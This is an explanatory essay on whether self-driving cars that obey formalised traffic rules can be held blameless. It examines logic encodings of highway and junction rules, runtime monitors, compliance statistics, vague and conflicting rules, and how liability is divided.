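# Whether obeying traffic law makes self-driving cars blameless, and where strict obedience fails

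## The argument that an obedient car cannot be blamed

A self-driving car is driven by an automated driving system (ADS), a set of sensors, computers and software that works without a human watching over it. Engineers generally design an ADS to follow the traffic code, the written rules on speed, right of way, lane markings and so on. Suppose such a car comes up behind a stalled van on a two-lane road with a double centre line, which the local code forbids drivers to cross. If the car waits, it breaks no rule, but it may sit there for an hour, and if a motorcyclist rides into the back of the growing queue, someone will ask whether the car contributed to the crash. If the car crosses the line while the other lane is empty, passes the van and returns, as many human drivers would, it breaks a rule but nobody gets hurt. This example raises the questions of whether obeying the traffic code is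 enough to keep a car, or the people who build and run it, free of blame, and whether breaking the code is enough to put them in the wrong.

In 2015, Rizaldi and Althoff of the Technical University of Munich considered collisions between two self-driving cars in which it is unclear which car is responsible. Their paper, *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed treating the rules in legal texts as engineering requirements. If someone can prove that a vehicle always satisfies those requirements while it drives, they wrote, "then it cannot be held responsible in a collision". They called their work a first step. It put five highway rules from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic into formal logic and left consulting legal experts for later.

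Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Engineers can encode traffic law as statements that a computer can check.
2. A vehicle built to satisfy those statements will comply with them on the road.
3. A vehicle that complies with them is acting lawfully.
4. Acting lawfully is enough to be blameless.

Rizaldi and Althoff argue for the encoding step and part of the compliance step. Their procedure checks a trace, a record of positions, speeds and accelerations like the one a car's black box keeps, so it can establish that a car complied on a given trip, but not that it always will. They don't argue for the steps from compliance to lawfulness or from lawfulness to blamelessness. This gap is a little harder to notice because the paper uses "accountable", "responsible" and "liable" as if they meant the same thing.

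One of the five rules requires road users to avoid damaging others, and its formal version forbids any contact. Read strictly, this means a car breaks the rule even if another car hits it while it is standing still, so the promise that an obedient car cannot be blamed never applies to an actual crash. Read charitably, the promise applies to a car that obeyed the other four rules.

The argument also relies on an unstated converse, that a vehicle which breaks a rule is to blame. This doesn't follow from the four premises, because even if everyone who obeys is blameless, some who disobey may be blameless too. But the proposal needs it, since the aim was to determine which of two cars is accountable, and clearing the obedient one does that only if the other is at fault.

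The converse has some support in practice. In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017), the legal-reasoning researcher Prakken reviewed Dutch law and found that liability for traffic offences depends very largely on whether someone broke a traffic rule and, in some cases, whether harm followed. Dutch courts seldom accept excuses. Yet Prakken also classes as illegal but socially acceptable a case close to the stalled van, passing a stationary vehicle when nothing is approaching but the rules forbid changing lanes.

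### How the car decides what to do

Whether an encoded vehicle will comply depends on how an ADS works. An ADS is usually described as having three stages: perception, prediction and planning. Perception turns the output of cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range-finder) into a model of the scene, including lanes, signs, vehicles and people. Prediction estimates where everything will go next. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis, says its software forecasts many possible paths for each road user, because a cyclist moves differently from a car.

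The planner then picks a trajectory and works out the steering, braking and acceleration it needs, updating the result as the scene changes. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), a collaboration between Ford and Stanford, gives the planning horizon as about ten seconds. Modern planners treat this as an optimisation problem. Some criteria are penalties to keep low, such as the penalty for a jerky ride. Others are hard constraints, which the software may never violate. If a designer makes the double line a hard constraint, the planner can choose only trajectories that end behind the van. If crossing the line merely carries a high penalty, the car will go round once the wait is long enough.

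The planner can apply traffic rules only to the scene that the perception system reports. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) describes a car whose sign-reading software wrongly reports a limit of 80 mph on a residential street. The car would travel 50 mph above the true limit, and the planner would detect no violation. A proof that the planner never exceeds the limit it receives would still hold, but it would not protect anyone on that street.

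The other difficulty is that much of a current ADS is learned. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a strategy centred on a foundation model, a large neural network trained on data. A later Waymo post (2026) describes a "thinking fast and slow" design, in which one part processes sensor data rapidly for moment-to-moment control and a slower model, trained on images and text, reasons about unusual scenes. Engineers can put rule checks around such a network, but its own behaviour comes from training. Prakken had already pointed out that training does not aim to fully guarantee correct behaviour, and that the evidence for correct behaviour comes from testing.

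In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said that even the best AI models "still hallucinate" and that nobody can hit refresh on a moving car. He was criticising competitors who rely on a single end-to-end network, but his remark also casts doubt on any promise that a car will "always" satisfy its rules. A strong record over many millions of miles is good evidence about the next mile, but it can't show that a car will always obey, as Rizaldi and Althoff's sentence requires.

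### The layers of road law

A car that obeys the traffic code has complied with only the most visible part of road law. In the United States, each state writes its own code, usually by adapting a model text called the Uniform Vehicle Code. According to D'Amato and colleagues, this text rests on three basic responsibilities: to stay in the lane, to leave a reasonable following distance and to drive at a reasonable speed. A long list of specific rules on turns, overtaking and right of way builds on these.

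Besides following the traffic code, drivers have a duty of care, the general legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm other road users. The Uniform Vehicle Code reflects this duty by requiring drivers to take due care to avoid hitting pedestrians, whatever its other provisions allow. California's standard civil jury instructions go further, defining a failure to use reasonable care in driving as negligence and citing a ruling that ordinary care can include swerving as well as braking. A car that had the right of way, braked in its lane and hit someone it could safely have steered around may have obeyed every specific rule and still have been negligent.

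Courts also interpret the rules, some more strictly than others. In *Leming v. Texas* (2016), the state's highest criminal court held that leaving a lane is not an offence if it is prudent to do so to avoid a fallen branch or a straying cyclist. A Florida court applied a parking rule strictly, holding that stopping more than 12 inches from the curb gave the police sufficient grounds to intervene. D'Amato and colleagues caution that few violations reach an appeal court and that a ruling holds only in its own state, so developers will often find no guidance on a particular manoeuvre. Courts can also excuse a breach under the defence of necessity, when breaking the rule was the only reasonable way to avoid a greater harm.

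Dutch statute contains something similar. Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act forbids anyone to endanger or impede traffic. Prakken reads it both as a catch-all for dangerous conduct that no specific rule covers and as an implied exception to specific rules when following them would cause danger or obstruction. On that reading, a car that waits indefinitely behind the van could be violating Article 5.

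The wider law can therefore condemn a car that obeyed the traffic code or clear one that broke it. Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer and one of D'Amato's co-authors, gave an example of the latter in an interview, Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023). If a car crosses a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist while nothing is coming the other way, he said, "it may have violated the traffic code, but it hasn't broken the law". The stalled van is a harder case because a car that stops behind it faces no collision.

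### Kinds of blame, and who bears them

"Held responsible" can mean at least five things.

- An infraction is a breach of the traffic code, whether or not anyone comes to harm. In November 2026 a Waymo car drove around San Francisco with a parking ticket stuck to its windshield, as Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, reported.
- Civil liability is an obligation to pay for harm. In the Netherlands the owner of a car that hits a cyclist normally pays, even if the driver broke no rule.
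- Criminal guilt exposes a person to punishment. Dutch law makes it an offence to cause, through one's own fault, a traffic accident that kills or seriously injures someone.
- A regulatory sanction restricts or removes permission to operate. California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 as an "imminent hazard", according to Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.
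- Moral blame is the judgement of other people, with or without a legal finding. After deadly incidents involving pets, Waymo published more about its technology in an effort to build trust, as Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, described.

Proof that a car obeyed the traffic code fully rebuts an accusation of a traffic infraction. Against a charge of negligence or a criminal charge, it is useful evidence, and probably strong evidence in a country like the Netherlands, where such cases depend heavily on whether someone broke a rule. It helps much less against strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness, or with a regulator who is worried about how the fleet will behave in the future.

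A car cannot pay damages or go to prison, so "the car is not to blame" has to mean that some person or company is not. The candidates are the maker of the vehicle or its software, the operator who runs the service, the owner, and the passenger. *Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy* (2019) relays the US road-safety regulator's advice that states should consider how to divide liability among them. California has chosen the maker for moving violations. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced a process for police to send the manufacturer a "Notice of AV Noncompliance".

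In the misread-sign example, *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* concluded that the law of the time would hold the occupant of the driver's seat responsible, although the fault lay in the automated system. The paper also describes a proposal, from people who expect near-infallible products, that improved safety should justify moving all liability from the manufacturer to the owner. The proposal shows some of what is at stake commercially, because if proof of obedience clears the manufacturer, someone else has to bear the injured person's costs.

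### Why the idea attracts people

Those who favour law-abiding cars have better reasons than protecting manufacturers from lawsuits, including predictability. Drivers who follow the rules expect to travel safely, and Gerdes argues that if cars reliably uphold their duties to others, people who also follow the rules will have nothing to fear from them. He sees no legal basis for the rival approach, which the industry calls naturalistic driving, where a car speeds when the human drivers around it do.

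Another reason is democratic control. When a legislature lowers a speed limit, human drivers may not slow down, but a fleet that complies with the code will. D'Amato and colleagues treat this as a form of human oversight over the machines. They think a developer who finds a rule pointless should take it up with the regulator, because otherwise programmers would choose which laws to follow. Casey (2017), in *Amoral Machines*, reaches a similar conclusion from a more cynical premise. He argues that firms will design robots to minimise liability, whatever philosophers recommend, so the real designers of machine morality are ordinary citizens, who shape the law as "democratic stakeholders". But Casey's argument weakens the narrow claim, because a firm that minimises liability will consider everything that can cost it money, and traffic tickets are a small part of that.

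The third attraction is an escape from crash dilemmas, which descend from the trolley problem. In that thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the car version, a child runs into the road, and the car can miss the child only by swerving and overturning with its passenger inside. Casey reports that about 90% of people surveyed would divert the trolley but only 68% of professional philosophers would, and that small changes to the story shift the answers a lot. Carmakers have learned to avoid the subject. When a Mercedes executive seemed to put passengers ahead of pedestrians in 2016, the outcry led the company to say the executive had been misquoted.

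A car that only had to obey the law would not have to rank one person's life above another's. Gerdes argues that the car owes a duty of care to each road user and may not breach its duty to one person to rescue another. If a cyclist cuts in front, the car does everything it physically can to avoid the cyclist, short of drawing a third party into the crash. Prakken argues more broadly that the legal and ethical demands on cars "almost completely coincide", because traffic ethics and traffic law serve the same two values, safety and efficiency. Prakken adds that Dutch courts hardly ever see true dilemmas and focus far more on whether the driver took enough care to stay out of one.

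Obeying the law offers less protection from blame than it seems to. When D'Amato and colleagues apply their own rule to a case where a pedestrian steps out and an oncoming car fills the other lane, the self-driving car brakes in its lane and may hit the pedestrian. That response is defensible, but someone still had to choose it.

These defenders also want something looser than strict obedience to the traffic code. D'Amato and colleagues would let a car set aside a specific rule to avoid an imminent collision, as long as it endangers nobody else. Prakken thinks the behaviour of such machines should be "rule-guided" instead of "rule-governed", with the law as one factor among several. An early commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society warned that programming a car to "slavishly follow the law" might be "foolish and dangerous". The defenders favour obedience to the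 law as a whole, including the duty of care and the courts' interpretations of the law. Rizaldi and Althoff's five formulas encode only a small part of that.

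## Writing a traffic rule so that a machine can check it

Formalisation means translating a legal rule into a logical or mathematical statement that a computer can check. Researchers formalised other kinds of law long before they tried traffic law. In the 1980s, one group encoded the British Nationality Act in Prolog, a programming language built on logical rules. Rizaldi and Althoff considered this approach but rejected it because a Prolog rule about overtaking assumes that someone already knows when a car is overtaking. A car's black box records only positions, headings, speeds and similar data, so an engineer has to define "overtaking" in those terms. Rizaldi and Althoff instead chose a more expressive logic and wrote their rules in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step.

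### Five highway rules as formulas

In their scheme, the trace of a drive is a finite list of events. During some events time passes, and the car's position, heading, speed and acceleration change continuously. Other events are instants at which the set of lanes the car occupies changes or its brake lights switch on or off. The trace holds the same data about nearby vehicles. A car complies if all five formulas are true at every moment of the trace. Since any stretch of time contains infinitely many moments, the checking procedure instead tests the starting state and then each event in order.

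The rules cover only highways, partly because highways have no pedestrians, cyclists or oncoming traffic. They therefore don't cover the case of the stalled van and the double line.

The rule against causing damage treats each vehicle as a shape on a flat map. The car's shape may never overlap the edge of the road or the shape of another vehicle. The formula does not depend on which vehicle moved, so even a stationary car breaks the rule when another car hits it.

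The Vienna Convention, the source of the speed rule, requires drivers to adapt their speed to the road, the weather and other traffic as well as to the signs. The formula requires only that the car's speed stay below the limit for the stretch of road it is on. As printed, it makes driving at exactly the limit a breach. Rizaldi and Althoff found visibility especially hard to define and suggested that roadside equipment might one day send cars a speed limit that took it into account.

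Rizaldi and Althoff also simplified the treaty's braking rule, which permits braking only for safety reasons and requires the driver to show brake lights. They thought "safety reasons" too abstract to formalise, so their formula requires only that the brake lights be on whenever the car's acceleration is negative. Taken literally, it requires brake lights even when the driver just lifts a foot off the accelerator and lets the car slow down by itself.

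The lane rule took the most work to formalize. The treaty requires drivers to keep to the rightmost lane if possible, except when overtaking. In the formula, the rightmost lane is the lowest-numbered lane in which no other vehicle is level with the car. Overtaking begins when a corner of the car touches the lane divider with another vehicle ahead, and ends when the car is wholly back in its original lane with that vehicle behind it. Under this definition, a driver who pulls out but drops back without passing has not overtaken, so the time spent across the divider counts as a breach. Whether it was lawful to pull out therefore depends on what happened later. This is workable for judging a finished trace but awkward for a planner that has to decide in the moment.

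The formula also contains a slip. It requires the car to be in the rightmost lane whenever it is "not a priority vehicle *or* not overtaking". An ordinary car is never a priority vehicle, so the condition always holds and the car must stay in the rightmost lane even while overtaking. It can't pull out to overtake either, because changing lanes means briefly occupying two lanes. The sentence beneath the formula shows that Rizaldi and Althoff meant to exempt both priority vehicles and overtaking cars, and changing "or" to "and" would correct the formula.

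A one-symbol slip in a first attempt is forgivable, but Isabelle would not have caught it. A theorem prover can prove that a checking procedure matches a formula, but not that the formula matches the law. Rizaldi and Althoff report a proof that their checking procedure matches their formula for the brake-light rule. *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* criticizes their paper and two of its successors for lacking verification that their methods are beneficial.

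Rizaldi and Althoff deliberately changed one part of the law. The treaty exempts priority vehicles, such as ambulances, from every rule except the one on damage. Rizaldi and Althoff exempt them only from the lane rule, because an ambulance that ignored the safe distance might cause a collision. That may be good policy, but an ambulance speeding to a hospital would violate their formula while complying with the treaty.

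### The safe-distance rule in numbers

The treaty requires a following distance large enough to avoid a collision if a vehicle makes an emergency stop, but it gives no figure. Rizaldi and Althoff derived one by assuming that both cars brake at the same instant and equally hard, then calculating whether any gap remains once both have stopped.

Two cars travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h, or about 67 mph) cover the same distance while braking, so they end with the gap they started with. Any gap above zero therefore satisfies the rule, even 10 cm behind a lorry. According to a footnote, however, there must in reality be a delay between one vehicle braking and the other. One second of reaction time at 30 m/s adds 30 m to the required gap.

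When the follower is faster, the formula errs in the other direction and requires too large a gap. Suppose the follower is doing 30 m/s and the leader 20 m/s, and both brake at 10 m/s². The follower needs 45 m to stop and the leader needs 20 m, so a gap of just over 25 m is enough. The printed formula requires more than 30 m because it keeps applying the braking equation to the leader for a second after it has stopped, as if it had rolled 5 m backwards.

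In 2020 a group that again included Althoff published a fuller version. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, calculate the minimum gap as follows:

own speed² ÷ (2 × own braking) − leader's speed² ÷ (2 × leader's braking) + own speed × reaction time

They assume a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 10 m/s² for the follower and 10.5 m/s² for the car ahead. If both cars are moving at 30 m/s, the follower travels 9 m before braking and 45 m while braking, and the car ahead stops in 42.9 m, so the minimum gap is about 11 m. A reaction time of one second raises the gap to 32 m, and reducing the follower's braking to 8 m/s² as well raises it to 43 m.

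The legal text is the same in all these cases. Whoever picks the reaction time and braking figures decides how close the car may follow. A court could reasonably find 11 m too close at that speed, even if the formula allows it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's formal model of safe driving, depends on similar choices.

### Rules with a clock in them

Most later work uses temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "at some earlier time" to ordinary logic. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) uses linear temporal logic, which can express that one thing must happen before another but not how long something must last. Maierhofer and colleagues used metric temporal logic, which adds intervals in seconds, for nine rules of the German autobahn.

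They drew on the German road traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They first restated each rule in precise ordinary language so that lawyers could check it, then defined the terms it needed, and then wrote the formula. Their safe-distance formula requires the car, at all times, to keep the safe distance from a vehicle ahead of it in the same lane, unless that vehicle has cut in during the last three seconds.

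The exception for cutting in improves on the 2015 work because it stops another driver's manoeuvre from putting the car in breach. None of the nine rules forbids contact itself. They govern how the car drives, so being hit from behind does not break any of them, and a record of compliance could help the car's maker after a crash.

The paper also defines other terms numerically. Traffic is congested if at least three vehicles ahead in the lane are travelling at 10 km/h or less. Braking is abrupt if it exceeds 2 m/s². On a stretch with no speed limit and no slow vehicle in front, a car impedes traffic if it drives below about 78 km/h. The paper rightly lists these figures as "user-defined" parameters, since most of them come from the engineers and not from the statute.

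Next, in 2022, *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, formalised five rules for junctions, covering stop signs, traffic lights, priority to the right, priority signs and left turns. It determines who goes first from a table of priority values for each sign and each direction of turn. The paper leaves out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, trams and police signals, and assumes that the car has an unobstructed view. These are large omissions for a junction, and the paper lists pedestrians and cyclists as future work.

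### How often human drivers break the formalised rules

A computer can check a formal rule against recordings of ordinary traffic as easily as against a self-driving car's trajectory. Maierhofer and colleagues tested their autobahn rules on more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways. Although each recording lasts only several seconds, just 63% of the vehicles kept the safe distance throughout, 78% kept to the speed limits and 95% avoided unnecessary braking. Only 37% obeyed all eight rules tested.

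63% of vehicles broke at least one rule. The failure rates for the separate rules add up to about 65%, so hardly any vehicle broke more than one, and the tailgaters and the speeders were nearly all different drivers. Every vehicle complied with three of the rules, but only because the situations they govern, such as reversing on the motorway, never arose.

The safe-distance test was, if anything, lenient. It assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, and more drivers would have failed with a longer one. The stop-sign rule is stricter, requiring the car to stand still for three seconds within a metre of the line. About 90% of the vehicles recorded at two German junctions complied, which Maierhofer and colleagues considered low because most of those vehicles never passed a stop sign. Most offenders rolled through at low speed, but some stopped on the line or just past it, which many police officers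 would let go.

Nearly two thirds of the vehicles on those highways broke a formalised rule within seconds. Violations this common count against the assumption that whichever car broke a rule is to blame for a crash, at least where nobody has shown that the violation contributed to it.

Compliance percentages also depend on how researchers count violations. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) scores planners on 25 rules, some of which flag even replayed expert driving at high rates. Its score divides violations by the length of the whole drive, including time when the rule doesn't apply, so a rule that seldom applies gets a high score almost automatically. The paper therefore uses the scores only to compare two planners in the same scenarios, not as safety rates.

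Human habits matter more now that driving models learn from human examples. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) tested a model that turns camera images and text into driving actions, after it had learned by imitating expert demonstrations. The model complied with the UK Highway Code's rule about safe speed 100% of the time in clear weather and on wet roads, 98.4% of the time in poor visibility, and 43.6% of the time on icy roads. The paper attributes the result on icy roads to the experts, who did not always comply themselves.

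Further training that rewards obedience can fix much of this. In situations where the car must give way, two such methods raised compliance to roughly 86–90%, and a third reached 100% in every condition tested. That last result is strong, but it doesn't prove that the network will always give way.

### From legal English to code

People wrote every formula so far by hand, and they covered only a few rules at a time, first five, then nine, then five more. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, a survey by Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), calls encoding an entire traffic code "arduous" and notes that researchers often start with a subset.

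One way to speed things up is to write the rules in a language that both lawyers and computers can read. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) does this for rules 170 to 183 of the UK Highway Code, which deal with junctions. It uses Logical English, a restricted form of English that converts directly into Prolog, and connects the rules to a small simulation with three roads and two junctions. Before entering a junction, a simulated car checks whether the rules allow it.

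Their treatment of violations is more useful here than the simulation, which illustrates the method but doesn't measure compliance. A roadside monitor records a *potential* violation whenever a vehicle passes a red light. A second program then checks whether the rules allowed that vehicle to pass, as they would an ambulance, and classes the violation as *mitigated* if they did and *punishable* if they didn't. Rizaldi and Althoff's check returns only true or false, so it can't record that a vehicle broke a rule but did nothing wrong.

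Some rules can be translated into a form a machine can check but no longer serve a purpose in a self-driving car. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* put 23 UK road rules into true-or-false logic and used them to test the automated features of three production cars. It raises the question of what should happen to the Highway Code's instruction to use all mirrors effectively throughout a journey when a self-driving car has sensors that cover the area directly behind it. A checker could still test for mirror use, but that would not make anyone safer.

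Researchers also use language models to translate traffic rules into code. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 translate 20 rules from German court decisions about the solid white line into Prolog. It got 15 right with a prompt that took it through four stages (who does what, what the scene looks like, the logic, the final code), 12 from plain language with worked examples, and 11 from a version of Logical English. The four-stage prompt's lead is only three or four rules, and because GPT-4.1 is an old model, the scores probably understate what current models can do. Someone still has to find the wrong translations, which may look as tidy as the right ones, before they reach a car.

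One of their worked examples resembles the case of the stalled van. The rule is that a driver on a road with a solid white line must not use the oncoming lane when overtaking. The resulting code prohibits the manoeuvre when both vehicles are "driving on" the same lane, the next lane carries oncoming traffic, and a solid white line separates the two lanes. Whether a broken-down van counts as "driving on" its lane depends on how an engineer has defined that term elsewhere in the program, and that definition determines whether the car waits or goes round. A lawyer who reviewed only the translated rule could easily miss this.

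### Repairing an unlawful plan before the car drives it

Checking a finished trace cannot prevent a violation. In *No More Traffic Tickets*, Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025) say that traffic rules are usually implicit and scattered across a car's software. They argue that engineers should state the rules explicitly in one place and enforce them with formal methods. One way to enforce them is with a run-time monitor, a program that checks each plan against the rules before the car acts on it.

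Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, built a monitor that also repairs the plan. It first finds when the plan would break a rule. A logic solver then selects a way to satisfy the rule. The safe-distance rule, for example, is satisfied if the car keeps its distance or is no longer in the same lane as the vehicle ahead. For each option, the monitor calculates the latest moment at which the car could leave its plan and still comply. If there is no such moment, the solver selects another option. The monitor then calculates which positions and speeds the car can physically reach without breaking the rule, and picks a smooth path through them. It checks the repaired plan against the rules again before handing it over.

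They used 150 scenarios from recorded highway and junction traffic to compare this with two methods that replan the whole path from scratch. The table shows how often each method found a lawful plan.

| Rule that the original plan broke | Repair | Replanning by optimisation | Replanning by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe distance and speed limit | 98.5% | 97.7% | 98.4% |
| Stop line | 98.9% | 69.7% | 67.0% |
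| Priority at a junction | 75.0% | 33.3% | 32.4% |

A repair took 114 milliseconds on average, and over 96% took less than 200. This partly answers *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, which argued in 2021 that legal reasoning would take too much computation for split-second decisions. Lin and colleagues also ran the monitor in a driving simulator and on a real Volkswagen van. The van's ordinary planner did not account for a stop line, but the monitor made the van stop there. The van waited about five seconds instead of the required three because the load from the sensors had slowed the computer.

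*REDriver* (2024) describes a monitor that intervenes earlier. The monitor scores how far each plan is from breaking a rule and changes the plan when the score falls to a set threshold. It also intercepts simple commands, such as switching the headlights to high beam, that a check on the car's path would miss.

Lin and colleagues' results were weakest on priority at junctions, where a quarter of the repairs failed. Some failures came from approximations in the method, and others occurred because the recording began in a state from which no lawful plan existed. Lin and colleagues claim compliance only "provided a feasible solution exists" and call for a separate fail-safe for the remaining cases. Rulebooks also address this problem, by ranking the rules so that software can break a lesser one first.

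The stalled van is a difficult case because the car always has a lawful plan, which is to stop and wait. A monitor whose rules forbid crossing the double line would reject every plan to go round the van, replace it with one that ends behind the van, and log a successful repair each time.

*TrafficSignBench* (2026) uses a measure that would expose this. It introduces 29 types of traffic-sign scenario because a planner can score almost perfectly on the usual benchmarks while systematically breaking traffic rules. Its main score multiplies compliance with the sign by whether the car reached its destination, so a car that gets stuck scores zero even if it obeyed the sign. The paper's reason is that nobody can tell whether a car would have obeyed a rule throughout a manoeuvre it never finished.

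### What a proof covers

Ten years after the original paper, Althoff still defends a modified form of its central claim. Althoff and colleagues write that compliance can be "fully controlled" unless other road users break the rules, and that responsible operators can therefore avoid liability claims. The new condition is an improvement because another driver can force a car to break a rule, but a car can also break one because it is wrong about what is around it.

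Every proof in this field shows that the car obeys the rules if the world matches the model. The model includes the map, the positions of other vehicles, a forecast of where they will go and figures for how hard everyone can brake. Sartor and colleagues assume outright that the sensor readings are correct. In their simulator tests, Lin and colleagues predicted other vehicles' movements by assuming constant acceleration, which human drivers don't maintain for long. Testing can't fully make up for this because critical situations are rare in recorded data, as Gressenbuch and Althoff point out in work on predicting violations.

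Perception is the hardest part of the model to verify. Manas and colleagues describe how a slight alteration to an image can make a neural network mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. They also report that exact verification of systems that combine neural networks with logical rules is NP-hard, so the computing time can become impractical as the system grows. Researchers therefore settle for approximate checks, or for statistical guarantees that the right answer lies in a set of candidates, but neither can show that a car will always obey a rule.

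The trace has the same weakness as evidence after a crash. Rizaldi and Althoff assume that the black box holds data on other vehicles as well as the car itself, but most of the data on other vehicles would come from the car's own sensors. If the sensors missed a motorcyclist and the car hit him, the trace would not include him, and the car would pass the check on all five rules, including the one against touching anyone.

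## Vague terms, exceptions and conflicting rules

Even a car with perfect sensors and a planner that always follows its formulas needs the right formulas. Engineers can write them only if the traffic code has a definite enough meaning, but some of its terms are vague. American codes, for instance, require drivers to keep to a "reasonable and prudent" speed and to stay within a single lane "as nearly as practicable". Some rules also have exceptions that nobody could list in advance, and some conflict, so a driver who obeys one breaks another.

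### How vague traffic law is

Traffic law is easier to encode than most law. Prakken describes the road as a relatively simple, closed and predictable world, governed in the Netherlands by a modest amount of legislation that seldom changes. The rules are mostly concrete, because road users have to coordinate quickly, and the rules rarely depend on what a driver was thinking. Prakken found only three genuinely open-ended provisions in the Dutch Road Traffic Act: the ban on endangering or impeding traffic, the offence of causing death or serious injury through one's own fault, and the rule that makes vehicle owners pay for harm to cyclists and pedestrians.

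The detailed regulations under the Act still contain some vague terms. Drivers must keep right "as much as possible", which Prakken takes to mean as far right as is reasonable in the traffic, since a purely physical reading would make little sense. They may use the hard shoulder only in an emergency, and they must stop at a yellow light unless they are so close that stopping is not reasonably possible.

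A self-driving car can break a vague rule by driving too cautiously. For safety, Google once capped its cars at 25 mph on roads with a 35 mph limit, and Californian police stopped one that was doing 24 mph with a long queue behind it. The state's code forbids driving so slowly as to impede "the normal and reasonable movement of traffic", unless the low speed is necessary for safety. This rule gives no minimum speed that the engineers could have programmed. According to Prakken, the police held that the car had broken it, although the car was well under the speed limit.

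Some encodings of traffic rules leave vague terms undefined. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, analysed all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code by hand and built a Prolog program that outputs the actions the rules require or recommend. Rule 226 requires headlights when visibility is "seriously reduced", which generally means the driver cannot see more than 100 metres. The program treats this as a single condition, "visibility seriously reduced", which the car reports as true or false. The program then gives an exact answer, but someone still has to decide whether 110 metres of visibility in drizzle counts as seriously reduced.

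### The speed-limit experiment

Even a numerical rule, such as a speed limit, leaves choices to the programmer. In 2013, Lisa Shay, Gregory Conti and John Nelson of the US Military Academy at West Point and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog presented an experiment called *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* They recorded a car's speed over a commute of about an hour. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, 52 programmers, working independently, then each wrote a program that counted the speeding violations and issued mock tickets.

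The programmers were third-year computer science students who had two weeks for the task, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). One group had to implement "the letter of the law". Another worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked. A third approach was to implement the law's intent and tolerate minor infractions.

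Beyer (2023), in *Can We Harness AI?*, reports that the "letter" group issued 498 tickets for the 66-minute drive and the "intent" group issued one. The driver had rarely exceeded the speed limit, and never by more than 10 mph. The individual programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit.

Much of the spread came from how the students counted offences, a question that had never needed a legal answer. A police officer with a speed gun takes a reading or two, but a car's log holds thousands. The students had to decide whether each reading above the limit was a separate offence or whether an unbroken run of them counted as one. If the log held one reading per second, 498 tickets would amount to little more than eight minutes of speeding. The students also had to decide how much speeding to tolerate. Hills pushed the car over the limit even with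 the cruise control set to it, which breaks the letter of the law but would rarely earn a ticket from a human officer.

The students told the researchers that they would not want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) mentions one exception, a programmer who would agree if she could build in a back door for herself.

The experiment was about enforcement, so it has limited bearing on driving. A planner does not have to count offences, and it can avoid the dispute by keeping its speed slightly below the limit. But anyone who wants to show afterwards that a car complied has to settle these questions. Rizaldi and Althoff settled them in the strictest way, by treating the entire trace as non-compliant if the car exceeds the limit for even a moment.

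The students' lack of legal training probably explains only part of the variation. *Cod(e)ifying The Law*, a later experiment, recruited experts in law and computer science, alone and in teams, to turn a statute into an advice tool. Its preliminary results also showed considerable variation.

### Conflicts, and exceptions that the law states

Conflicting rules are the easiest of the three obstacles to deal with, because the law often states which rule takes precedence. In the Netherlands, an official's instructions override signs and rules, so a car must stop at a junction if a police officer orders it to, even though another article forbids blocking junctions. Temporary signs override permanent ones, and the lowest of several conflicting speed limits applies. Two general principles cover much of the rest: a higher law overrides a lower one, and a specific rule overrides a general one.

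Prakken found one conflict that the statutes did not resolve. The ordinary priority rules give some drivers right of way, while Article 54 requires anyone who is reversing, changing lanes or making a similar manoeuvre to give way to all other traffic. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that Article 54 prevails. Before then, an engineer encoding both rules would have had to guess which one took priority.

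Classical logic is poorly suited to such conflicts because two rules with contradictory conclusions make the whole rule set inconsistent, and any statement follows from a contradiction. Defeasible deontic logic was designed for this problem. "Defeasible" means that a rule's conclusion holds only if no stronger rule overrides it, and "deontic" means that the logic can express obligations, prohibitions and permissions as well as facts.

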